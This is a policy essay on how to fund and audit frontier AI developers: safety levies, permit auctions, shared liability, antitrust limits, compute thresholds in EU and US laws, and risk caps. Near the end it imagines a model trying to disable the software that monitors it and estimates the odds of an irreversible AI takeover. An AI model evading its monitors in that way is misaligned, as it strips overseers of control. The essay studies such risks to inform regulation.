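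A company that makes a loss pays nothing under the EU's rule. Meta complained that this left profitable platforms to cover the costs of supervising the others. The same rule would exempt a frontier developer that spends far more than it earns, though a safety levy should reach such companies.

Meta and TikTok challenged their first bills in court. In September 2025 the EU's General Court annulled the decisions that set those fees, because the Commission had adopted its method of counting users in the wrong kind of legal act. The judges held that the method was an essential part of the fee and that the Commission should have set it out in a delegated act, a general rule that the European Parliament and the member states can block. They kept the fees in force for up to 12 months so that the Commission could correct the mistake.

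Developers could bring the same kind of challenge against an AI levy if the law referred only to "spending on compute" and left a regulator to work out the details informally. The dispute over platforms was about how to count users, and compute inside a company's own data centres is open to more dispute.

In the United States, public companies pay for the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which inspects the firms that audit them. Congress created it in 2002 after Enron collapsed. Each company's fee depends on its average market value. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal financial markets regulator, approves the board's budget, which was about $400 million in 2025. An auditor may not sign a clean opinion on a company's accounts while the company's fee is overdue. A similar rule for AI could stop an auditor from approving a developer that had not paid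 its share of the common fund.

Both levies pay for supervisors but not for auditors. Large platforms in the EU and public companies in the US hire and pay their own auditors. After Enron, Congress restricted the consulting that audit firms could sell to their audit clients and required the partners in charge to rotate, but it still let the client choose and pay the firm. Koivula and Tlaie use Enron to argue for a more drastic change than Congress made. They may be right, since a small AI assessor is much easier to pressure than a global accounting firm, but neither levy is evidence that their system would work.

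### What developers pay into now

The closest thing developers have to a common fund is voluntary and small. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded an industry association called the Frontier Model Forum. According to the Forum's *AI Safety Fund*, the fund of that name started in October 2023 with more than $10 million from those companies and from philanthropists, including Schmidt Sciences and the software entrepreneur Jaan Tallinn. At the bottom of their range, Koivula and Tlaie would ask one company for about that much in a single year.

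The fund has paid out two rounds of grants. In December 2025 it announced grants totaling more than $5 million to 11 recipients, chosen from over 100 proposals, according to Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees*. They included Apollo Research, for monitors to detect AI agents pursuing hidden aims, and SecureBio, for tests of whether AI agents can carry out tasks that would enable large-scale harm. The average grant was over $450,000, not much more than METR's computing bill. The Forum had requested these proposals about a year earlier, in late 2024, which is a long wait when a model can become obsolete within months.

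Koivula and Tlaie cite the developers' safety fund as a precedent for independent administration because the Meridian Institute, an outside non-profit, ran it at first. But Meridian announced in June 2025 that it was closing, and the Forum, an association of developers, now runs the fund. The Forum plans to spend the remaining money on narrow projects that address urgent bottlenecks.

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, runs a larger programme called the Alignment Project, which funds research into ways to make AI systems do what people intend and stay under human control. The project began in July 2025 with just over £15 million and has since grown to £27 million, including £5.6 million from OpenAI, according to the institute's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*. Its other backers include Microsoft, Anthropic, Amazon's cloud business, philanthropists, and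 agencies of the British, Canadian and Australian governments. Amazon's cloud business and Anthropic offered compute at the launch, according to Transformer's *UK launches £15 million AI alignment project*.

More than 800 applicants from 42 countries applied for funding in the first round, and the institute chose 60. They include economists at Yale and MIT who study how rules and incentives could keep AI systems under control, and physicists at Stanford who want to make the results of training more predictable. A single developer might not have hired these people, which is a good argument for an outside fund. With so many applicants, a bigger fund would probably have plenty of projects to choose from, though the next 60 might not be as good as the first.

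At the exchange rate Transformer used, £27 million is about $36 million. The two programmes' total funding, including money from governments and philanthropists, is therefore less than half of what Amazon alone might owe the AI Assessment Fund for 2026.

### Selling permits to train

A government could also raise the money by selling permits to use compute. In *What carbon markets can teach us about governing frontier AI*, Christoph proposes a system like the EU's carbon market, in which regulators cap total emissions and polluters trade permits. A regulator would decide which training runs are high-stakes, limit the total compute for them in a given period, and auction permits. Independent evaluators would set a risk multiplier for each developer, so one with strong safeguards would need fewer permits for the same run.

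If a permit covers 10²⁴ FLOP and sells for $1 million, a run of 2 × 10²⁶ FLOP would need 200 permits and cost $200 million. The developer would need only 160 permits, costing $160 million, with a multiplier of 0.8, but 300 permits, costing $300 million, with a multiplier of 1.5. Better safeguards would save it up to $140 million, and it could sell any leftover permits.

Christoph would spend the auction revenue on audits, evaluation facilities and other safety work in countries that lack them. This purpose is more international than the AI Assessment Fund's, and it would give countries outside the main AI powers a reason to support the scheme. But a country like the United States would have to pay for its own auditors some other way.

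The multiplier makes it even more important who pays the evaluators. In this example their judgement is worth $140 million to one company on one run, so a company that could choose its evaluator would have a strong incentive to look for one likely to give it a low multiplier. The multiplier can also raise the total amount of training allowed under the cap. A thousand permits allow 10²⁷ FLOP of training if every developer has a multiplier of 1, but twice as much if every developer has a multiplier of 0.5. That might be fine if the runs really were half as dangerous, but the regulator would have to trust the evaluators a great deal.

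Christoph concedes that compute is not the same thing as harm, and that developers might split a large run into pieces to stay below the threshold. The EU's carbon market issued too many permits at first and their price crashed, though the emissions it covers have since fallen by about 47%. A fund that depended on permit auctions would have been short of money for several years. Permits, unlike a levy, limit how much training takes place, but a levy gives auditors a steadier income.

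### Making rivals pay for a disaster

Under Friedman's plan for shared residual liability, developers would pay nothing in advance. If one frontier developer caused a catastrophe and couldn't pay all the damages, the others would have to cover the rest. Each one's share would depend on how risky it was, which a regulator could estimate from its compute, model size and AI revenue. He borrows the idea from state insurance guaranty associations, through which American insurers cover the claims on a member that becomes insolvent.

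Friedman cites estimates that the COVID-19 pandemic cost the United States $16 trillion, and an AI system might help someone release a worse virus. A developer that could pay only a fraction of such a sum has little financial reason to worry about the rest. If its rivals had to pay, they would have a reason to watch it, press it to be careful and share their safety tools with it.

In the Ash and Birch example, cutting safety budgets is no longer profitable once a disaster costs each company more than $40 billion, whichever of them causes it. Shared liability could raise the cost above that amount without requiring anyone to check a quota.

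The scheme works only if the surviving developers can pay. Suppose Birch causes a $400 billion disaster and can pay only $50 billion. Ash owes the other $350 billion and goes bankrupt as well. Because there are so few frontier developers, the scheme can cover a large accident but not the worst ones, which worry Friedman most. He acknowledges that it also relies on courts to find the first company liable.

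One objection is that developers might take more risks if they expected rivals to pay for the damage. Friedman's simplest answer is that nobody else should pay until the company responsible has run out of money. But he worries that this could destroy a developer that was about to make a safety breakthrough, so he also considers making rivals liable earlier and treating their payments as loans. He adds that the public already bears this risk, and that rivals can do more about it.

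Shared liability would leave each developer free to decide how to reduce the danger, while a fund's grant committee would not. But it can't replace a fund that pays auditors, because liability would compensate victims only after a disaster, and auditors need to be paid beforehand.

### Antitrust law

All of this involves competitors working together, and the Sherman Act, the main US antitrust law, forbids agreements between competitors that unreasonably restrain trade. In a proposed class action from September 2026, customers who pay for AI services accuse Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and SpaceXAI of illegally agreeing to slow AI development, according to The Legal 500's *Antitrust & Competition Technology Q3 2026 Update* (2026). The complaint relies on a call for "coordinated pacing" by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, and on public support from executives at rival companies.

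Paying for joint research or tests carries much less antitrust risk than agreeing to slow development. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* compares exchanges about model weaknesses, incidents and defences with the sharing of cybersecurity information, which federal antitrust agencies said in 2014 was unlikely to raise concerns. Talks about release dates, the pace of development or investment in training are riskier.

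A levy could accidentally create an antitrust problem by revealing what each developer spends on compute. If each developer pays 0.05% of that spending and the fund publishes the contributions, rivals can multiply a contribution by 2,000 to find the total. A $25 million payment means $50 billion of compute. The body that collects the money should therefore keep individual contributions confidential and should not have the developers' employees on its staff. Koivula and Tlaie want an independent non-profit to run their fund, partly for antitrust reasons.

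Most of the antitrust experts polled in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) opposed an antitrust exemption for the companies, though many wanted guidance from the agencies. One warned against weighing safety benefits against harm to competition at all, citing the Supreme Court's 1978 decision against the National Society of Professional Engineers. The society had defended its ban on competitive bidding among members by arguing that cheap engineering would endanger the public, but the court did not accept safety as a justification.

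Government officials have been just as wary. Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, said that regulation plus an exemption "sure sounds like moat-digging", according to Mondaq. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the industry's request for an exemption a ruse. OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, has said that the company doesn't need one for its safety talks with Anthropic and Google DeepMind, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI, Anthropic And Google DeepMind Discuss AI Safety*. Senators Jim Banks and Adam Schiff have proposed a narrow exemption, but it would cover sharing information about serious threats, not pooling money in a fund.

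Companies that wanted to set up a fund voluntarily could ask the Justice Department for a business review letter, which states whether the department intends to challenge a plan. The department issued several quickly during the pandemic for medical suppliers that wanted to work together, according to ProMarket, a publication of the University of Chicago's Stigler Center. Such a letter doesn't bind the department permanently or stop customers from suing. The National Cooperative Research and Production Act can limit damages in such lawsuits for joint research that companies have reported to the government. Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements* describes that protection as only partial for agreements about the pace of development.

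The best answer to the antitrust problem is to make the payments compulsory. If Congress imposed a levy, developers would be obeying a law and would not need to agree with one another. A state would have to be more careful, because the Supreme Court ruled in 2015 that a North Carolina dental board controlled by practising dentists could not claim the state's immunity from antitrust law without active state supervision. A California fund with a board controlled by developers could have the same problem.

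### Free riding

A compulsory levy also deals with companies that would rather let others pay. Suppose five developers would each gain $30 million from a safety tool that costs $50 million. None of them would buy it alone, but if they split the cost, each would pay $10 million and come out $20 million ahead. If one refused, the other four might still go ahead at $12.5 million each, and the one that refused would get the tool for free. All five can see this, so each waits for the others to pay. The Frontier Model Forum lists four companies among the backers of its AI Safety Fund, and Meta and xAI are not on the list.

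A levy in one country can't reach developers elsewhere, so a Chinese company could use whatever an American fund published without paying into it. This would be good if the fund published a tool that makes models safer, because an accident in China could hurt Americans too, but it would be a real drawback if the research also made models more capable. The fund could withhold such results, but it would then lose some of the benefit of pooling.

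Companies might also cut their own safety budgets by whatever they paid into the fund. A developer that owed $100 million could take the whole sum from its safety team's budget, leaving total safety spending unchanged. The money might still do more good outside the company, especially if it paid for audits. A law could prevent such cuts by setting a minimum for internal safety spending that doesn't count the levy.

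### Who would control the fund

Those who pay for a fund usually want a say in what it does. Developers could fill its board, write its standards, or quietly prefer assessors who cause them little trouble. If payments were voluntary, developers could also threaten to stop paying. One antitrust expert in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's poll noted that industries have a long history of setting anticompetitive standards in the name of safety.

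This worry already applies to a body that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google want to create. OpenAI confirmed in September 2026 that the three companies were working on it, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). They reportedly plan to call it the Standards Authority for Frontier AI. Stan (2026) reported in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* that they modelled it on FINRA, the organisation that regulates American brokers. Brokers pay for FINRA through fees, but the SEC oversees it and has to approve its rules. The AI companies want to start theirs by early 2027 without government oversight, according to The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape*.

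The new authority would support outside testing before a model's release, write rules for reporting incidents and certify auditors, according to 李's *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, a Chinese financial news site's summary of The Information's reporting. 李 also reports that some people in the industry fear the authority will become a barrier to entry, particularly for developers that release their models for anyone to download. A body that certified auditors and was funded and directed by three large developers could be used to keep competitors out.

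A levy fixed by law would remove the threat to stop paying, and a board without a developer majority would make it harder for developers to control how the money is spent. Legislators could still abolish the fund, however, and its staff could leak confidential information to developers. In 2025 the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have abolished the PCAOB and given its work to the SEC, although the Senate dropped that part. The accounting firm KPMG paid a $50 million penalty in 2019 after partners obtained confidential lists of the audits that the PCAOB planned to inspect, with help from current and former PCAOB employees. AI assessment is a much smaller profession than accounting, and its experts often move between companies, charities and government, so a fund would need strict rules on job moves and shareholdings from the start.

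Koivula and Tlaie's fund could also make assessors dependent on its managers. If it paid for every assessment, an assessor that fell out with them would have no other source of paid work. The fund could reduce the managers' power by choosing at random from a list of qualified assessors and publishing its reasons whenever it removed one. Developers would still have some leverage, because even an assessor with secure funding can't examine a model without the developer's permission.

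## The case for audits set by computing power

An audit law has to specify which developers auditors examine and how thoroughly. Legislators could base both on the amount of compute used to train a model. So far, they have used compute almost entirely to decide which developers a law covers.

### Switches and sliding scales

A compute threshold imposes either all of the requirements or none. If the law sets it at 10²⁶ FLOP, a developer that trains its largest model with 9.9 × 10²⁵ FLOP is exempt, while one that uses 2% more must meet every requirement. A sliding scale would instead make audits deeper or more frequent as compute grew.

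Suppose a law requires four weeks of auditing for a model trained with 10²⁵ FLOP. If audit time rose in proportion to compute, a model trained with 10²⁷ FLOP would need 400 weeks, or nearly eight years. Adding four weeks for every tenfold increase would give a more practical 12 weeks. This schedule would also fit how models have improved, because developers have generally had to multiply their compute for each further step in performance.

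A sliding scale gives developers less reason to keep their compute just below a particular level. A developer that concealed half its compute would avoid little more than a week of auditing under the tenfold rule, but might escape the law altogether under a threshold.

None of the main laws and bills has such a scale. The EU's AI Act comes closest, with two thresholds. According to CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* (2026), developers must have technical documentation and a copyright policy for models trained with at least 10²³ FLOP. At 10²⁵ FLOP or more, they must also evaluate the model, assess and reduce its risks, report incidents and protect it against intruders. The FRONTIER Act has a single compute threshold. It requires more of the larger developers above that threshold, but measures their size in dollars rather than compute.

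### Which developers each rule covers

The EU's AI Act presumes that any model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP poses a systemic risk, whatever the company's revenue. The developer can try to argue otherwise, and the European AI Office can also classify smaller models this way. The Act lets developers do the required evaluations themselves. A voluntary code of practice calls for outside evaluators, but CSIS notes that a developer can do without them if its model is similar to one already considered safe enough, or if it can't find suitable experts. The second exception could matter a good deal while experts are so scarce.

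California, New York and Illinois have adopted the same test for which developers carry most of the duties. A developer must have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ FLOP and had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year. Latham & Watkins' *California Assumes Role as Lead US Regulator of AI* describes the test in SB 53, and *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* describes it in the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act.

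Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025) reported that New York's RAISE Act originally included a yearly independent audit. The final version only requires developers to disclose whether they used outside evaluators. The state also replaced its compute-based test for identifying large developers with California's revenue test, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*. California had already dropped its own planned audits.

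Illinois kept the audit requirement in SB 315. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* describes it as the first US law to require yearly outside audits of large frontier developers. The bill passed the state Senate 52 to 5 and the House 110 to 0 (LegiScan, *IL SB0315*), so industry opposition to audits is not always enough to remove them. The audits start in 2028, which leaves about a year and a half to train auditors, according to MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight*.

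The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) sets three tiers of obligations for developers. Anyone who has trained a model with more than 10²⁶ FLOP is a frontier developer and must publish a report on each new model. A "large" frontier developer has also taken in more than $50 million and spent at least $1 billion on AI development over the previous 36 months, and must undergo a yearly audit. A "very large" one has taken in more than $5 billion and spent at least $10 billion, and a federally licensed verifier must assess it continuously and report at least every six months.

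Anthropic would combine its revenue and spending tests with a lower compute threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP, Quartz reported. Developers above it would have to test their models and have at least one qualified outside evaluator review the findings.

The table shows how these rules and a blueprint from ARI would treat an imaginary company that has $600 million in yearly revenue, all from AI, and trains its largest model with 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

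| Rule | Training compute | Size of company | Outside examination | Covers the imaginary company? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 10²⁵ FLOP, or named by the AI Office | Any | Only under the voluntary code, with exceptions | Yes, if it offers the model in the EU |
| SB 53 (California) | 10²⁶ FLOP | $500 million revenue | None required | No |
| RAISE Act (New York) | 10²⁶ FLOP | $500 million revenue | None required | No |
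| SB 315 (Illinois) | 10²⁶ FLOP | $500 million revenue | Yearly audit from 2028 | No |
| FRONTIER Act, large developers | 10²⁶ FLOP | $50 million revenue and $1 billion AI spending over three years | Yearly audit | No |
| FRONTIER Act, very large developers | 10²⁶ FLOP | $5 billion revenue and $10 billion AI spending over three years | Continuous assessment | No |
| Anthropic's framework | 10²⁵ FLOP | $500 million AI revenue or $1 billion AI research spending | Evaluator reviews test results | Yes |
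| ARI's blueprint | 10²⁶ FLOP | $100 million a year on training | Government examiners | No |

The company earns enough for the state laws to apply, but its training run used less than a third of the computing power they require. Illinois's law and the FRONTIER Act both add later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning (training in which a model gets rewards for good answers) to the original run. If the company spent another 8 × 10²⁵ FLOP improving the same model, the total would reach 1.1 × 10²⁶ and the model would count as a frontier model under both.

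If the company had instead started with a run of 2 × 10²⁶ FLOP, all three state laws would cover it, and Illinois would require it to have an auditor from 2028. The FRONTIER Act would require a yearly audit if the company had spent $1 billion on AI development over three years. It would still be far below the top tier, since three years of revenue at $600 million a year comes to only $1.8 billion.

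The federal bill might prevent Illinois's audits from starting. The sponsors' summary, the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), says states could not impose new duties of their own on frontier developers for audits, transparency about catastrophic risk or incident reports. It names the laws of California, New York and Illinois as examples of the statutes the sponsors meant. OpenAI also wants Congress to write the main provisions of those three laws into federal law and then override the states, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026).

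### What the auditors would examine

ARI's *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier* distinguishes two kinds of audit. Compliance assurance checks whether a developer follows its published safety framework, and adequacy assurance checks whether the framework is good enough.

Suppose a company promises in its framework to test every new model before release for its ability to help with biological weapons. A compliance auditor would pick a model, ask for its test records, compare their dates with the release date and find out who approved the release. An adequacy auditor would also ask whether those tests could have revealed a dangerous ability, and might have other experts repeat them.

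The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) requires the first job. An auditor checks whether developers have complied with the law's requirement to write and follow a framework. The framework must cover ten subjects, including how the company decides that a model is dangerous, how it protects unreleased models from theft and how it manages the risks of using its models internally. An auditor can therefore object if the company has left out one of the ten subjects, but not if what it wrote is weak.

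The auditor must get "all materials reasonably necessary", including unredacted copies of what the developer publishes. The developer can require the auditor to read them on its premises and can restrict note-taking and copying. The developer chooses and pays the auditor, but neither may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee can't depend on the result. Within 30 days of getting the report, the developer must publish a redacted version and send a redacted copy to the state. A state official who wants to see the redacted text might have to ask the developer to reconsider the redactions.

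The duties to have a framework and to hire an auditor both start on January 1, 2028. Auditors would have little compliance to review early that year if California's law did not already require the same companies to have frameworks.

The yearly audit in the FRONTIER Act follows Illinois's closely, sometimes word for word, but it gives auditors access to "personnel" and "systems" as well as documents. This could make a big difference, because the engineer who ran a test may admit that it crashed halfway through and nobody had time to repeat it, even if the documents record only that it was run.

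Licensed verifiers would also judge whether very large developers' safeguards are adequate. The company could limit a verifier's access only to protect its secrets, and the verifier would have to describe any serious limit in its report. The report would go to the government and the company at the same time, so the company couldn't negotiate over a draft that officials had never seen. A verifier would lose its licence if a model it had approved turned out to be inadequately protected, unless it had identified the problem and the developer had ignored its advice.

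The bill's test of adequacy is whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, considering how likely and how large each is. A model that its developer expects to bring $500 billion of benefits would pass even with a 1% chance of a disaster that costs $10 trillion, because the expected loss is $100 billion. A verifier could reject the developer's estimate of the benefits, but people who know how to test a model for biological risks are unlikely to also be experts in economic forecasting.

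King, in *The FRONTIER Act Is Congress's Best*, praises the bill for licensing verifiers instead of fixing technical standards in law, because the best methods will change. This is a good reason to leave the methods open, but it doesn't explain why the goal should be a comparison of costs and benefits. Very large developers would have to hire a verifier within a year of the government licensing the first one with room for a client, so the requirement would never take effect if nobody qualified for a license.

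ARI would avoid the wait by having the government do all the examining at first, because it sees no healthy market in private verifiers yet. Federal teams would test the models, and a separate team would examine each developer's safety practices, much as the Federal Reserve continuously supervises the largest banks. Tests can show that a model has become dangerous and the developer has done nothing about it, while an examination of the company can show that it never ran its own tests.

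Embedded evaluators would extend standing supervision by working inside a company every day, much like its own staff. AI Futures Project wants something similar for the assessors who would estimate a company's risk of causing a catastrophe. An evaluator who attends meetings can learn about a worrying result the day it appears, while a yearly auditor might not hear of it until the company has released the model and replaced it. As in other industries, evaluators who share an office with a company's staff for years may start to see things the company's way, and they also learn secrets that would be valuable to rivals.

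Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, now runs AVERI, a non-profit institute for AI auditing. In *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), he and his colleagues propose four levels of assurance to show how much confidence an audit deserves. At the lowest level, auditors examine particular systems for a limited time. At the highest, they continuously verify a company's claims, using methods that should work even if the company tries to deceive them. A yearly review of documents would presumably rank near the bottom.

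Legislators could use such levels to create the sliding scale that current laws lack. A developer might need the lowest level of assurance for a model trained with 10²⁵ FLOP, and one level higher for each tenfold increase in computing power. The rules could not take effect until auditors had developed reliable methods for the top levels, but developers would know years in advance what the next generation of models would require.

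### Why measure compute at all

A regulator wants to know how dangerous a model is, but no one can test for that until the model exists, and by then employees may already be using it. A developer knows its compute budget in advance, because it has to reserve the chips and decide how much data to use, so it can notify a regulator and hire auditors before training begins.

Compute is also easy to quantify. An auditor can multiply the number of chips by the time they ran and the operations they sustained each second, then compare the result with an estimate based on the size of the model and its training data. If the two are far apart, something is wrong with the records.

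A very large training run is hard to hide from a determined inspector. A run of 10²⁶ FLOP can occupy 100,000 chips for about a month. The electricity supplier will notice, and so will the cloud company if the developer rents the chips. Such runs are also so expensive that a small developer, such as a university laboratory, would not trigger an audit by accident.

Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, recommend using compute as a first filter to pick out models that deserve a closer look, but not to determine what their developers must do. This modest claim answers much of the criticism. Flagging some harmless models is acceptable if the next stage places little burden on their developers, but missing a dangerous model is a more serious failure.

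The public can see much less of a developer's compute than an inspector can. Epoch AI, a research group that estimates the training compute of leading models, listed only three above 10²⁶ FLOP as of May 2026, according to CSIS: OpenAI's GPT-4.5 and two versions of xAI's Grok. The list is probably incomplete, because developers rarely publish the figures and Epoch has to work from what it can find. If it were complete, SB 53 would not cover Anthropic or Google, which is very unlikely to be what California's legislators wanted. Without published figures, outsiders can't tell which developers the state laws cover, and a company that decided it was just below the threshold might go unchallenged for some time.

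### Where the measure fails

Developers keep finding ways to get the same performance from less compute. Ho and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models*, estimated that the amount needed to reach a given level had halved about every eight months, with a plausible range of five to 14 months. At that rate, a level of performance that takes 10²⁶ FLOP today would take an eighth as much in two years:

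10²⁶ ÷ 2³ = 1.25 × 10²⁵ FLOP

A model as capable as those the law now covers would then be far below the state thresholds. It would drop below even Anthropic's proposed 10²⁵ after about 27 months. This matters a lot if models can help someone make a virus once they reach some fixed level of skill, but less if danger comes only from the newest and largest models, whose compute also keeps growing.

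The same trends can make a threshold too broad. As chips get cheaper, more companies can afford 10²⁶ FLOP, and regulators may waste their attention on models well behind the frontier. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) make this criticism of SB 1047, a California bill that Governor Newsom vetoed in 2024, in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*. The bill's drafters tried to solve the problem by counting a training run only if it also cost more than $100 million. They set a second threshold of 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP for fine-tuning a covered model, according to an analysis by the California State Assembly.

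In the month of the SB 1047 veto, OpenAI released o1, a model that reasons at length before it answers and did much better than earlier models at mathematics and programming. A smaller version, o1-mini, also beat many leading models at programming, and Ball and Ramakrishnan are almost certain that the bill would not have covered it. Models of this kind improve when the user gives them more time to reason. If two companies ran identical models but one used ten times as much compute on each question, they could get quite different abilities from them, but a threshold based on training compute would treat both companies the same.

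Epoch AI estimated in 2025 that OpenAI had trained GPT-5 with less compute than GPT-4.5, although GPT-5 was the better model. OpenAI had apparently got more improvement for its money by putting compute into the later stages of training. If GPT-4.5 used more than 10²⁶ FLOP and GPT-5 used less, a state law could require a safety framework for the older model and leave out its more capable successor. OpenAI would still count as a frontier developer, but the framework has to cover only its frontier models. Epoch expected OpenAI to return to larger runs with GPT-6, so GPT-5 may be a brief exception to the rule that more capable models use more training compute, but such an exception could still last for the whole commercial life of a model.

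Distillation creates another gap. A model trained on a stronger one's outputs can gain much of its ability with a small fraction of the compute. An early version of New York's RAISE Act covered distilled models that cost at least $5 million to train, but legislators later removed the provision. CSIS thinks they may have realised that developers could produce small, powerful models using techniques the law didn't mention.

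It can also be unclear which computation counts toward a threshold. When Ball and Ramakrishnan wrote in 2025, observers thought that training after the first stage took 10 to 20% of the total, up from about 1% when legislators first proposed thresholds. The newer laws count this later training, but other questions are still open. For example, a developer might use 8 × 10²⁵ FLOP in its main run, lose another 10²⁵ when the run crashes and has to restart from an earlier point, and use 1.5 × 10²⁵ to have another model write training data. If everything counts, the total is 1.05 × 10²⁶ and a law with a threshold of 10²⁶ applies, but excluding either the lost work or the written data would put the developer below the threshold.

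Ball and Ramakrishnan also ask what should happen if models keep learning while customers use them, or if a covered model discovers a design that lets its developer train the next one with much less compute. Legislators could answer all these questions, but three states might answer them differently, and the answers would need frequent revision.

Someone therefore has to be able to change the threshold in whichever direction is needed. California's Department of Technology can only recommend changes for the legislature to adopt, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*. Legislators had removed a power for the attorney general to adjust which developers the law covers. The FRONTIER Act would let a Commerce Department official raise the compute threshold but not lower it. That would help if training runs of 10²⁶ FLOP became commonplace, but it would not address smaller models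 that had become dangerous through efficiency gains and distillation. The EU's power to name individual models below the threshold is better suited to that problem.

### Covering companies instead of models

Ball and Ramakrishnan would apply the law to whole companies, for example those that spend more than a certain amount each year on AI research or compute. They estimate that only five to ten American firms build frontier systems, so the law would cover few companies, and a company would not escape it by training more efficiently.

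A developer can also pose risks apart from its models. It may know of a new training method that would be dangerous in the wrong hands, or employ someone who could sabotage its safety systems. An auditor who can examine only models above a certain size might miss both. Financial regulators supervise banks and insurers as companies for similar reasons, since these firms change their products faster than legislators can write rules for each one.

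Most of the American rules already combine the two approaches. The state laws apply their heaviest duties to companies with both a large model and high revenue, and the FRONTIER Act adds development spending. Representative Franklin has praised the federal bill for tying coverage to investment in research, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). But investment counts only after a developer has trained a model above 10²⁶ FLOP. A company could spend $20 billion on AI research and have no duties under the bill if its methods were efficient enough to keep every model below that threshold.

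Revenue tests leave a different gap. A laboratory that had spent $12 billion over three years and trained a model with 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, but had nothing on sale, would not meet the revenue condition in the state laws or in the upper tiers of the FRONTIER Act. It would not have to be audited, even if its own researchers used the model every day. Anthropic's framework would cover it, because research spending is enough without revenue. The gap matters in practice because investors have been willing to fund AI laboratories for years before they have a product.

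A company-based rule has its own weakness because it ignores small firms by design. When Newsom vetoed SB 1047, he warned that smaller, specialised models might become as dangerous as the expensive ones the bill covered. A rule based on research spending would also miss a 20-person start-up that distilled a dangerous model. ARI hopes regulators will eventually define a frontier model by what it can do, which would be the right test if they could apply it. Ball and Ramakrishnan think it is too early for that, since experts still disagree about which abilities are dangerous and how to measure them.

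For now, the best rule would probably cover any company that spends a great deal on AI research or trains a model above a fairly low compute threshold, and let a regulator add others by name. The spending test would catch efficient developers and laboratories without revenue, and the compute test would catch a newcomer that trained one very large model. A threshold as low as 10²⁵ FLOP would bring in some harmless companies, but their audits could be short if the depth of an audit depended on compute.

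### How audits connect to spending duties

Compute can determine which developers are covered, how much safety work they owe and how much auditing their models need. Suppose a developer uses 10²⁷ FLOP in a year for research and training, including 2 × 10²⁶ for its largest model. That model puts the developer above a threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP. A minimum safety share of 10% requires it to use 10²⁶ FLOP for safety research. On the sliding scale that starts at four weeks, the model needs a little over nine weeks of auditing.

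The threshold is based on a single model, even though the safety share depends on everything the company does. A developer that trained ten smaller models instead of one large one might escape the law, despite using the same total compute and having as much to spend on safety. A law with both duties would do better to base coverage on total research compute, one of the measures Ball and Ramakrishnan suggest.

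The auditor could check both with the same records. Large developers keep logs of which jobs ran on which chips and for how long. An auditor could add these up to find the total, then sample the jobs labelled as safety research and ask staff what each was for. No current law would let an auditor do this. In Illinois, auditors can see what they need to check a company's duties under the law, but those duties don't include spending a set amount on safety.

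The FRONTIER Act would make a minimum-spending rule easier to introduce, because developers would already have to add up their spending on AI development, training, modification, security and evaluation to know which tier they belong to. A later law could require them to spend some percentage of this total on safety. At the threshold for the top tier, which is $10 billion over three years, 10% would be $1 billion. The law would still have to define safety research, which the bill doesn't do. The bill's current definition of spending also creates a small perverse incentive, since a company that has spent $9.9 billion would move into the tier with the strictest audits if it spent another $100 million on better security.

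If compute sets every obligation, a developer that understates its compute reduces all of its obligations at once. An auditor can guard against this by starting from the developer's chips instead of its logs. For example, 200,000 chips that each sustain 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second can perform about 2.5 × 10²⁷ operations in a year. A developer that reports using 10²⁷ for research and training would have to explain the other 1.5 × 10²⁷. Some of that will be idle time, and most of the rest should be usage billed to customers.

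## The case against fixing budgets

A company can meet any safety budget and still release a dangerous model. For this reason, some critics of fixed budgets want binding rules on results, which could be stricter than any budget, while others oppose new mandates and would rather reward companies for being careful.

### A limit on risk

Suppose a developer catches its newest model trying to switch off the software that monitors it. If the law only requires 25% of compute to go to safety research, a company that meets that share complies even if it keeps using the model. If the law instead limits the risk of catastrophe to 1% a month, and outside assessors put the company's risk at 2%, the company has to act. It might lower the risk to 0.5% by withdrawing the model, or to 0.9% by keeping it in use under much heavier monitoring. Both options meet the limit, so the company can choose the cheaper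 one. Research that doesn't lower the risk won't help it comply.

This is a major reason AI Futures Project prefers a risk cap to its own compute minimums. A cap would reward companies for using safer but more expensive designs, such as models whose reasoning people can read, and for giving a named employee the power to withdraw a model. Companies might agree to use safer algorithms that are ten times less efficient, since each would lower its own assessed risk. A cap would also let a company with a strong safety case go ahead, whereas requiring a fixed share of compute for safety slows careful and careless companies alike.

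The group's example of 1% a month comes from a rough calculation. It covers the period between Automated Coder and the point at which AI beats the best human experts at virtually every mental task. The group supposes that this period would last 18 months at full speed and carry a 75% chance of an irreversible AI takeover. It supposes that a risk cap could reduce the chance to around 40% without letting China get ahead. If three companies each run a risk of 1% a month for 18 months, the total comes out close to that:

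1 − 0.99^(3 × 18) ≈ 42%

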